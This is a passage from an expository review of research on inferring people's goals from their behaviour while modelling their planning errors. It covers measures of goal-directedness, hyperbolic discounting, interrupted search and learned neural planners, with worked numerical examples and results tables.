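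Kosoy presented the conjecture as opposing Armstrong's claim that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. A reader objected that two different utility functions can share the same best policy, so the conjecture would not let anyone infer $U$. Kosoy answered that an AI doesn't need to recover $U$ exactly, as long as its behaviour serves $U$. For example, someone's policy might be the best available with a human brain's computing power, and the AI would look for the best policy available with more computing power. Kosoy also thought the formal statement was probably false, but that another version might work.

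Instrumental subgoals are an obstacle to any such version. A person who earns a fortune and gives it to hospitals may score highly whether the goal is wealth or health, even though the best policy for wealth would never give any of it away. Even a true version would apply only above some level of $g$, and nobody has shown that people reach that level.

It is also unclear whether such a measure can apply to people. In another discussion of inferring goals from intelligence, a sceptic gave the example of a committee. If its members have already reached an efficient compromise, its decisions maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions, and an observer could recover something like that sum. But real committees waste time, bargain badly and contradict themselves, and the sceptic saw no way to recover the compromise they would have reached except by predicting how they would deliberate.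 A person with conflicting desires may be more like a real committee than an efficient one.

### Agents and devices

Kosoy's definition assumes that the agent has some goal and asks how well the best explanation works. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare such explanations directly with the hypothesis that a system has no goals. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is a utility function with a planner that usually takes the best action and errs at random otherwise. A device is therefore much like the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Each class starts with a probability of 1/2, and after a record of behaviour the probability of an agent is

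$$P(\text{agent}\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid \text{agent})}{P(D\mid \text{agent})+P(D\mid \text{device})}.$$

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which still allows more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation, by about 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away. The route was poor, but the balloon was so hard to reach that few device rules would have led there. The joint prior needs to recognise this kind of approximately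 correct planning.

Another test shows how much depends on which agents the prior allows. The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the prior included only agents that keep a single goal, the device explanation fitted this path better by a factor of about a trillion. After Orseau and colleagues added agents that occasionally change goals, the agent explanation fitted the same path better, by an even larger factor.

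These results rely on short lists of goals and simple devices. With a Solomonoff prior over all computable devices, the advantage of the agent explanation is bounded, because one of those devices is a general interpreter that can run any agent's planner and utility function. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter in bits. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner relies on the same fact.

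A speed prior on devices weakens this trick, but creates the opposite problem. In Orseau and colleagues' set-up, the prior penalises devices for every step of computation but doesn't penalise agents for the computation their planning requires, so everything might look like an agent. They suggest correcting this by penalising the length of utility functions twice, with a weight of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is the length in bits. They offer this only as an example, and the behaviour of a person or a thermostat doesn't determine whether two is the right number.

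### Scoring a mouse and its cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid priors on goals by asking how well a given goal predicts behaviour. For a utility function $U$, they consider noisily rational policies $\pi_\beta$ at every level of reliability $\beta$, and pick the one that best predicts the observed policy $\pi$. Its score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is its advantage over a uniformly random guess:

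$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D\Big(\log\pi_\beta(D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, $|D|$ is the number of options in each, and the logarithms are natural.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting policy predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling the utility of cheese changes neither score, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. The measure therefore avoids one of the scale problems that affect averages of utility functions.

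$\beta$ can also be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 too. That makes sense for studying whether behaviour is an accident, but in value learning it would bring back the negated pair. An AI learning values would need the signed version that MacDermott and colleagues mention in a footnote, where the score is negative if the agent does worse than random.

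When the goal is unknown, they search for the utility function with the highest score. They tried this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The score fell as the agent's actions became more random. They then kept the agent optimal but extended the goal from one square to as many as four. The score relative to the true reward fell because more policies now did well by chance, but the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular. Similarly, someone who would be happy with any coffee but always stops at the closest café seems to prefer that café. If they moved house, an AI that maximised the inferred goal would still send them there, even if another café were now closer.

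The measure also formalises the worry about subgoals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as highly on those variables as on the target. Suppose that the commuter's choice of road affects her pay only through her arrival time. Then she looks at least as interested in arriving at certain times as in being paid, and a simplicity prior may well favour arrival time as her goal. If the AI makes this mistake, it does no harm until her pay stops depending on when she arrives. After that, the AI keeps hurrying her to the office for no benefit.

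As for $R_\pi$, MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score relative to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as environment states, and mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. Excluding actions is convenient when modelling a mouse, but people often care about their own actions, such as whether they keep a promise, and a utility function that covers only outcomes could miss this.

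### Can such a measure be objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because the result always depends on the model the observer brings. In one of their examples, a black hole takes the place of a mouse's cheese and captures the mouse whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is then as good as optimal behaviour, so the observer can't tell whether the mouse wants to reach the black hole.

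This shows less than it may seem to. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero on anything it cannot affect. They interpret a low score as a lack of evidence, which seems right for a mouse whose choices make no difference.

Their objection about the level of detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want to eat that particular piece, to eat any cheese, to stop being hungry, or to keep another mouse from eating the cheese. All of these goals lead to the same prediction in the maze, but an AI trying to help the mouse would act differently depending on which one it assumed. Experimenters can separate some of these goals by offering other foods or adding a second mouse, but for every goal they establish, there is a slightly more specific one they have not tested.

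Rajcic and Søgaard also show that other agents make a planner's competence harder to judge. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and one walks away. It may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Scoring its competence requires knowing what it believes about its rival, including what it thinks the rival believes about it. The calculations quickly become intractable, and most human choices involve other people.

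Everitt and colleagues use a method that might help with limited planners. They measure what an agent can do in controlled tests, compute the best it could achieve with those abilities, and compare this with what it actually does. By that standard, a person who cannot work out a digit of pi is fully competent when they guess. The method suits the joint prior well because it compares a bounded planner's performance with the best its own abilities allow. But the tests measure ability only if the person is trying to pass them, so the researcher has to assume something about the person's goals before measuring.

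### Measuring intelligence before goals

A writer on LessWrong proposes the opposite order, using instrumental subgoals to measure a machine's intelligence first and then identifying its goal. A machine that makes only paperclips and one that makes staples would both seek energy and resources, so an observer can judge how intelligent each one is by how well it acquires them. Counting staples would wrongly make the paperclip machine look stupid. The observer then compares machines of the same design and intelligence. Any remaining difference between them, such as what they finally build, is a candidate for the goal.

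This turns the entropy objection around, because a subgoal that serves almost every purpose is useful for measuring competence. Since all the machines share it, comparing them removes it from the candidate goals. However, the writer points out that goals can affect intelligence. An impatient agent gathers fewer resources because it wants results now, and an agent that wants to die as soon as possible gathers hardly any. By this measure, a monk who has given away his possessions would look like a poor planner, even though he may be an excellent one with unusual aims.

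The comparison also requires agents that share a planner and differ only in their goals. Designers of machines can easily arrange this by copying the planner and replacing the goal. But two human commuters who take different roads may differ in their goals, their habits or both, and an observer who assumes they plan alike has already chosen a prior over planners.

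## Inference with hand-written models of human error

Researchers can test joint inference without a prior over all possible planners. Between 2015 and 2023, several groups wrote a few planners by hand, implicitly gave every other planner zero probability, and inferred goals and planning errors together. The indifferent and perverse planners do not affect these inferences because none of the groups included them.

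### Temptation and a closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues started with noisily rational planners and added two systematic errors, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, an outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its utility, where $k$ is the strength of the discounting. If $k=1$ and each step is a day, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day they change their mind and take the $100. The commuter who sets her alarm on Sunday and switches it off on Monday shows the same pattern.

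A *naive* planner expects to stick to its plans, while a *sophisticated* one predicts its own changes of mind. Each hypothesis about a person specifies their utilities, beliefs, type (naive, sophisticated or no discounting), value of $k$ and noise level. Evans and colleagues gave each component an independent uniform prior over a limited range, divided the continuous ranges into a grid, and computed the posterior by going through the combinations.

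In one of their examples, Alice walks through a small grid of streets towards a vegetarian café but turns into a donut shop on the way, although the same chain has a branch closer to where she started. Her route is a mistake whatever she wanted, because she could have gone to the nearer branch for donuts or kept walking to the café.

Some illustrative numbers show how naive discounting explains the route. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a donut is worth 6 and then −3, and the café is worth 2 and then 6, so the café is better overall by 8 to 3. The near donut shop is 5 steps from the start, the far one 6 and the café 8. With $k=1$, the options have these discounted values:

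| Alice's position | Near donut shop | Far donut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| One step from the far donut shop | (behind her) | 2.00 | 1.70 |

Alice sets out for the café because it has the highest value at the start. When she is one step from the far donut shop, the donut is worth $6/2-3/3=2$ and the café, now three steps away, is worth $2/4+6/5=1.7$, so she goes to the donut shop instead. Beth has the same utilities but is sophisticated. She foresees that the direct route would end at the donut shop, so she takes a ten-step detour to the café. At the start, the café by this route is worth 0.68 to her, which is still more than the near donut shop.

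An observer who knows everything except the café's later utility can estimate it from Alice's walk. She would have headed for the near donut shop if that utility were below about 3.5, and would have resisted the far one if it were above 7.5. The observer can therefore conclude that she likes the café more than donuts, but not so much more that she could resist them. The posterior that Evans and colleagues computed follows the same pattern, although very noisy choice remains a possible explanation.

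False beliefs add another ambiguity. Suppose Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If she believed it was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her route provides no evidence about how much she likes them.

### How people read the same walks

Evans and colleagues then showed the model an agent that ate donuts on two trips and took the long way round to the café on another. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café trip only as noise. The 0.59 depends on the prior over planners and rises if high noise has a lower prior probability.

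Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent said the agent preferred the café. They describe this as agreement between the model and the majority, but 54 per cent is only 27 people, and 50 coin tosses would produce at least 27 heads about a third of the time. The 54 per cent is also a share of people, whereas the model's 59 per cent is a level of confidence. If all 50 people had been 59 per cent confident in the café and had given their best guess, all 50 would have chosen it. The result is better evidence against the idea that people judge an agent's preference by what it chooses most often, since anyone who did so would have answered "donuts".

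People's explanations of the routes are more informative. A group of 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without any earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked those explanations higher.

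The model does this because temptation explains Alice's route only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. If the café's later utility in the example above is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, only a fifth of the prior lies between 3.5 and 7.5. Bayesian inference therefore penalises an explanation that needs finely balanced utilities, without a separate penalty for complexity.

These experiments measure success by agreement with human judgements. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, explains that the researchers treated these judgements as a "gold standard" for simple, everyday situations. That seems reasonable for choices about lunch, but it would not help where people misjudge one another. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative standard as a priority.

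They also had to decide what counts as an error. They treat Alice's undiscounted utilities as her preferences and the discounting as a bias. The factor $1/(1+kd)$ could instead be part of her utility function, in which case Alice really does care more about the next few minutes and her only mistake is failing to predict her future choices. Both accounts predict the same walk, but an AI that treats discounting as a bias would steer her past the donut shop, while one that treats it as a preference would let her go in.

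### Procrastinators and short-sighted planners

A companion paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), added more planners to the same framework. Kumar describes planners that estimate the value of their options from random simulations, as well as greedy and myopic ones. The companion paper showed that an observer who assumes optimal planning misjudges these agents' preferences, and that the errors can be arbitrarily large. One of its scenarios involves procrastination.

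Procrastination can mislead an observer about what a person values. For example, a task takes effort worth −6 and brings a benefit of 10 a day later, so it is worth 4 before discounting. With $k=1$, doing it today is worth $-6+10/2=-1$, and doing it in two days is worth $-6/3+10/4=0.5$. A naive planner postpones the task, makes the same calculation when the day arrives, and postpones it again. With every postponement, an observer who assumes noisy rationality without discounting becomes more confident in the false conclusion that the person doesn't think the task is worth doing.

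### Planners that stop searching early

People who discount hyperbolically misjudge the value of outcomes, but people also make mistakes because they stop planning too soon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans part of the way to its goal, carries out that part, and then plans again. The agent searches with A\*, a standard method that explores states that seem to lie on a short path to the goal. It judges each state by adding the length of the path to that state to a rough estimate of the remaining distance.

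The search is imperfect partly because the agent may give up after any state it explores. With the main settings, it explores about 40 states on average before giving up. It also picks the next state partly at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(-f/\gamma)$, where $f$ is the estimated total cost and $\gamma$ is the noise. At the main setting of $\gamma=0.1$, a state that seems one step worse is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen, so nearly all the errors come from stopping early and from the rough distance estimate.

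In one puzzle, an agent wants one of three coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. A short-sighted agent may use its only key on the nearest door, find a second locked door behind it, and have no way to reach the gem. This happens because its search for a plan stops at a promising point, before the agent discovers the second door.

The observer's algorithm starts with a uniform prior over goals and keeps a collection of hypotheses, each made of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the algorithm shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predict the agent's movements. It extends a partial plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or departs from it, so it doesn't need to work out the best route to every goal in advance.

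The main comparison was Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with noisy rationality. That method has to compute a full policy for each goal, and in most of the puzzles it couldn't finish the calculation properly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore added a version that was given the agent's whole path in advance and could concentrate its calculations there. A real observer wouldn't have the whole path while the agent is still moving, but this version separates the effect of the error model from the effect of limited computation. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first once the agent had completed three-quarters of its path.

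| Puzzle | Possible goals | Interrupted search | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality with the path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Ordinary noisy rationality does no better than guessing in the gem and server puzzles, but it beats interrupted search in all four puzzles when the path is known in advance. Much of the new method's advantage at this stage therefore comes from needing less computation, not from modelling mistakes better. In the gem puzzle, the new method took 0.86 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for ordinary noisy rationality.

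The model of mistakes matters more for confidence. At the same point, interrupted search assigned the true goal average probabilities of 0.61, 0.90 and 0.87 in the last three puzzles, while noisy rationality with advance knowledge assigned it 0.42, 0.45 and 0.53. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that their model puts the randomness in planning rather than in each action, so a few steps can be strong evidence for a particular plan. This is an advantage only if people plan that way, and the test data can't establish whether they do, because the imperfect paths came from the same planner that the observer assumed, with the same settings.

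They therefore also tested the algorithm on other planners. When the agents gave up searching much sooner than the observer assumed, accuracy in the gem puzzle fell from 0.73 to 0.53. When they used a much cruder distance estimate, accuracy in the word puzzle fell from 0.87 to 0.43. Five people also produced 30 paths each, and the algorithm's accuracy in identifying their goals was 0.79 in the gem puzzle and 0.73 in the word puzzle. The results with people are encouraging, although five people solving puzzles is a small test.

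In a pilot study, eight people watched ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with inferences from the interrupted search model and 0.51 with those from the noisy rationality model (1 would be a perfect linear match). On one path, the agent walked away from a key and then came back for it. People realised that it must need the key for the blue gem. The noisy rationality model still gave the yellow gem a higher probability, because undoing an earlier step is a fairly likely accident under that model.

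### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) keeps the interrupted search and adds two more kinds of mistake. An agent can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", and it can carry out an action it did not plan. These additions account for errors that stopping a search early doesn't explain, such as misspelling a word or dropping a block.

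They compared the full model with noisy rationality and with reduced versions that each left out one kind of mistake. People watched 16 animated paths in the gem puzzle or 10 of 16 in the word puzzle, and at several points chose the goals they thought most likely. They earned more money the more probability they put on the true goal. The full model correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people in the gem puzzle, and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the word puzzle. Overall, it matched people better than any of the alternatives.

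The largest differences come from particular mistakes. In one path, an agent wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses up a key on the first door instead of collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck at the second. People recognise the goal as soon as the agent opens the first door, even though they can see that it will fail, and the full model also infers the goal at that point. The noisy rationality model lowers the probability of the red gem and raises that of the yellow one, because the agent can still reach the yellow gem without a key. In the word puzzle, given "paer", the noisy rationality model favours "reap", which takes fewer moves from there than "pear".

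Allowing for more kinds of error can make inference worse, because it gives the observer more ways to explain a path, and some of those explanations will be wrong. In the gem puzzle, models that allowed for only mistaken actions did slightly better than the full model on paths that contained no other kind of mistake. In the word puzzle, other models also slightly outperformed the full model on mistaken plans and actions.

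Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to maximise its correlation with these same human judgements, which somewhat inflates the correlations. To check for this, they compared the models across many settings, and the full model usually still did better. The best fit in the gem puzzle had $\gamma=0.5$, so a state that seems one step worse is only about seven times less likely to be explored next. People's judgements therefore fit a much more erratic planner than the one in the earlier experiments.

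Observers also didn't need to identify a mistake to infer the goal. When asked afterwards, they noticed that something had gone wrong in 81 per cent of the gem paths with mistakes and 70 per cent of the word paths, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20 per cent of the time. Asking people to describe human error may therefore be a poor way to find out what they assume about it.

The model's treatment of mistaken goals relies heavily on assumptions the designer makes in advance. An agent has one original goal for the whole episode and can only switch between that goal and a garbled version of it. At the best-fitting setting for the word puzzle, each confusion has a 20 per cent chance of ending at every step, so the chance that it lasts more than thirty steps is about one in 800. The model cannot represent someone who sets out to spell "pear" and decides halfway through that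 "reap" is a better word. That is harmless in a puzzle with an assigned word, but people do change their goals, and an AI needs some way to distinguish a change of mind from a lapse.

### Inferring how much someone thinks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the typical search effort before inferring goals. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers it from behaviour. In one example, an agent chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. When finding the orange star requires a harder search, the agent goes to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star is no longer than before. As in the foot example, noisy rationality cannot explain the switch because it does not account for the difficulty of the search. An observer who infers that the agent has a small search budget can help by pointing it towards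 the orange star.

Their method applies to *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. Computing what an agent would do with a budget of 20 steps also shows what it would do with every smaller budget, so testing all budgets up to 20 takes no longer than testing 20 alone. The method learns a probability distribution over budgets for each agent or group, and a reward function that all the groups share. It looks for the most probable settings instead of computing a full posterior over rewards.

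Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with an unknown reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The new method predicted 44 per cent of their next moves correctly, compared with 20 per cent for noisy rationality and 16 per cent for a model that always searched 20 steps ahead. It also recovered the five search depths almost perfectly.

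The method still got more than half of the moves wrong, even though Jacob and colleagues knew the exact form of the planner because they had used it to generate the data. They attribute the remaining errors to incorrect estimates of the rewards. Some errors must also come from the agents' partly random choices, which can't always be predicted. But if their explanation is mostly right, the method inferred the agents' planning much more accurately than their rewards.

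They then used 46,994 rounds of a game in which people describe one of three colours so that a partner can pick it out. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will understand a word. For example, a speaker may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch matches "purple" better. When players were grouped by skill, the method identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time, against 83.9 for noisy rationality. When rounds were grouped by difficulty, it scored 82.7 against 83.5. A listener model that takes words literally already scored 83.3, so there was little room to improve. The inferred budgets were more interesting. The weakest players appeared to choose words literally, while the stronger ones sometimes reasoned about their listeners.

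In chess, the method predicted 44.17 per cent of human moves when it grouped players by rating. The best comparison model with the same grouping predicted 43.77 per cent, and a model that imitated players without search predicted 42.06 per cent. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available per move. The increase with time is good evidence that the budget reflects real thinking, because slower games give players more time to search.

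In the chess experiment, however, Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win and inferred only how far they searched. A parent who deliberately loses to a child would therefore look like someone who barely thinks ahead. The assumption is safe for most online games between strangers, and it makes the budget much easier to estimate, but the results provide no evidence that the method can separate weak play from an unusual goal.

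### From puzzles to a person's values

All these experiments use short lists of goals. The longest list in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' experiments has twenty goals, and their algorithm used ten hypotheses per goal, so 200 hypotheses were enough. If a person's values depended on just thirty independent yes-or-no questions, there would be about a billion possible goals, and ten hypotheses per goal would come to about ten billion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest building goals from a grammar, which could cover infinitely many without listing each one. They also note that the goals they model are final, whereas people usually want things for the sake of something else.

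A short list of possible goals may omit the true one, and the algorithm can then infer a wrong goal. For example, an agent in the gem puzzle might be collecting keys for a friend and not want any gem. The probabilities of the three gems must still add up to one, so the algorithm may become confident about whichever gem lies nearest to the keys. An extra hypothesis for "something else" would help the observer notice the problem, but the observer would have to specify what an agent with some other goal is likely to do.

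In these studies, the observer also knows the environment, including every wall, door and restaurant, and in most of them the agent does too. Evans and colleagues allow false beliefs, but only about a few facts, such as whether a shop is open. Twenty such facts would allow about a million possible states of the world, and a belief assigns a probability to each. This is a serious practical obstacle, but an observer can at least investigate the facts, and can often ask people what they believe or see how they react to new information.

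The choice of which errors to model is harder to fix. If a person makes a mistake that none of the planners can produce, the observer has to attribute it to noise, to one of the modelled errors, or to the person's goals. For example, a diner who walks to the far donut shop out of habit would appear in Evans and colleagues' model to prefer that branch, to think the near one is closed, or to have given in to temptation. Adding habit to the model would cover this case, but there will always be another error to add. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that earlier work had accounted for specific human shortcomings, but that the general problem of inferring the goals of an agent of unknown rationality had received little attention.

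Better data can reveal behaviour that none of the planners fits, and so show that the list of errors is incomplete, but as Alice's discounting illustrates, researchers still can't tell from the data whether the new pattern is an error or a preference. In the puzzles, researchers can check the inferred goals because they assigned or programmed them, but they have no such way to check inferences about a person's values.

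Writing planners by hand is therefore a good approach when researchers understand the task and the common mistakes, as they do for route finding or chess. Filan (2020), in an interview with Shah, points out the difficulty of doing this for values as a whole: researchers would have to know exactly how people fall short of their goals before they could code it in. Shah's alternative was to have a machine learn the errors and the goals at the same time.

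## Learned planners and the cost of a wrong model

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) argue that any hand-written model of human error will be wrong somewhere. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and an AI that believed this might delete her draft so that she could write it again. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn the planner instead of specifying it by hand.

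### A neural network as the planner

The network takes a map of the environment and a reward function, and returns a policy. Its layers imitate value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding optimal policies. Value iteration gives every square of a grid a value and repeatedly updates it from the values of neighbouring squares, so squares on the way to a reward also get high values. Unlike the standard algorithm, the network has adjustable weights, so training can make it plan badly in a consistent way, for example by underestimating the risk of slipping.

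The network is also differentiable, so researchers can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would change the predicted actions. They can then adjust the planner, the rewards or both using gradient descent, which makes many small changes to reduce the prediction error.

Learning both the planner and the reward function requires further assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and use one neural network as the planner for all of them. In his interview with Filan, Shah said that neural networks tend to favour simplicity, so using one works rather like a simplicity prior on planners. The assumption that planning is the same across environments doesn't exclude a planner that minimises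 reward, because such a planner can also work the same way everywhere.

To exclude it, they tried two further assumptions separately. The first is that the researchers know the rewards in some environments. The network learns the planner in those environments, and the researchers then freeze its weights and infer the rewards in the others. The second is that the person plans almost optimally. The researchers first train the network to imitate an optimal agent in simulated environments, then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

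Starting training from a near-optimal planner is a practical version of the earlier idea that a prior should favour approximately correct planners. But training does not penalise moving away from that starting point, so, as Filan pointed out, the strength of the assumption depends on incidental settings such as how long training lasts. He suggested penalising the distance from the optimal planner's weights. Shah agreed that this would be easier to control, and said he had used the starting point because it was the first approach he thought of.

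Some experiments could plausibly use known rewards. Filan mentioned that economists can pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anybody who maximises expected utility. But people with biases about probability may not value tickets that way, and those are the people whose planners the researchers want to learn.

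### Results with simulated biases

Shah and colleagues tested the methods on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. They simulated twelve people. Six were an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner, and two planners that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were versions of these that chose their actions noisily.

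They scored each method by giving its inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measuring how much true reward that planner earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages their results over the six planners without noise, the six with noise, and all twelve.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
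| Learned planner, known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact value iteration | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, and the researchers didn't need to know which that was. Knowing some rewards helped less than Shah had expected. Most of its advantage over the near-optimal start came from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, where knowing some rewards earned about 98 per cent of the maximum and the near-optimal start earned about 76 per cent.

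Shah and colleagues nonetheless concluded that replacing an exact planner with a network loses much more than learning biases gains, because exact value iteration earned 98 per cent for the optimal planner, about ten points more than either learned version. Exact planning also did better for the five biased planners without noise, but it did very badly for most of the noisy ones. They reported only one exact planner, and an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise would probably have done much better, so neither comparison settles how useful learning is.

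The test was also lenient, since an observer who assumed optimal planning still scored 86 per cent with the naive discounter, almost as much as with the optimal planner. Shah and colleagues suggest that the observer only has to see where the person ends up, because a perfect planner can then go to the same square and stay there. The myopic planner is harder to learn from because it settles for nearby rewards and never finds the best one. Among the planners without noise, both learned versions scored lowest on it.

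### Better prediction with worse goals

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each combination of planner and rewards predicted actions after they moved the walls. For the optimal planner, the network trained with neither assumption predicted 72 per cent of the actions correctly but obtained only 3 per cent of the maximum reward. The near-optimal start predicted 64 per cent of the actions and obtained 89 per cent of the reward, while exact value iteration predicted 26 per cent and obtained 98 per cent. In this comparison, the methods that predicted actions better were worse at inferring what the person wanted.

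The low accuracy of exact value iteration is partly an artefact, because many squares have several equally good moves and the observer can't know which one the person will pick. But that doesn't explain why the best predictor earned so little reward. It scored 2.6 per cent for each of the twelve planners, which suggests that its rewards, when interpreted as goals, depended very little on what the person did. Shah told Filan that the planner and the rewards together produce the right behaviour, but the rewards alone are fairly arbitrary. Optimising an arbitrary reward function earns roughly nothing in these grids, because positive and negative rewards were about equally common.

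These experiments illustrate Christiano's point about prediction. The known rewards or the near-optimal starting point, rather than the prediction score, determined which part of the model was the goal.

Shah and colleagues also caution that they tested the method only on simple problems with simulated people, and that real people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task, which would break the assumption of a single planner. Filan added that much human bias consists of false beliefs about the world, whereas the simulated people mostly planned badly with correct information. By the 2020 interview, Shah was "not at all convinced" that the method would matter for aligning advanced AI, although he still expected AI systems to need some way of inferring preferences.

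### Wrong actions, wrong information and unseen plans

A learned planner can still be misspecified, because no network covers every way a person might think. Steinhardt and Evans describe mistakes an observer can make about a person even when the observer correctly judges how well that person reasons.

An observer may be wrong about which actions are available. Suppose a tunnel would halve the commuter's journey but her van is too tall for it. An observer who doesn't know this may conclude that she hates tunnels. Recordings of behaviour also don't come divided into actions. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, somebody attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow shows anything about the pilot's values depends on what happened in the pilot's head beforehand. Software that labels the blow as an action treats it as evidence of those values, and the inference algorithm can't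 correct a wrong label because it never observes the mental process.

A wrong model of what a person knows can also lead to wrong inferences about what they want, as in the earlier noodle shop example. If a model leaves out forgetting, it may infer that someone who keeps resetting a forgotten password wants to reset passwords. Models of limited information usually represent what a person has or hasn't seen, but this person has seen the password many times. To explain the resets, the model needs an account of why people remember some strings of characters and forget others.

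The observer may also miss a long-term plan. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the plan could be correct on all 100, but small errors in the details may push its accuracy below 99 per cent.

A score that rewards well-judged confidence does not reliably fix this. Suppose the wrong model gives the action on each boring day a probability of 0.999, and so gives the action on the last day only 0.001. If the right model gives every day's action a probability of 0.95, the full record favours the right model by about 6.5 to one. If the right model is a little less accurate in its details and gives each action only 0.9, the record favours the wrong model by about 34 to one.

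However, people who work towards a goal may do the work differently from people who enjoy it. A student with an exam coming up revises her weakest topics, for example, and a model that knows about the exam can predict this. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this argument is reasonable but give a discouraging precedent from language modelling. Models that represented sentences as trees, as linguists do, predicted the next word less well than models that treated language as little more than a chain of words. Steinhardt and Evans suggest putting more weight on predictions that are closely tied to the person's goals, such as what happens on day 100. That would help here, but the observer can identify those predictions only if it already suspects what the goal is.

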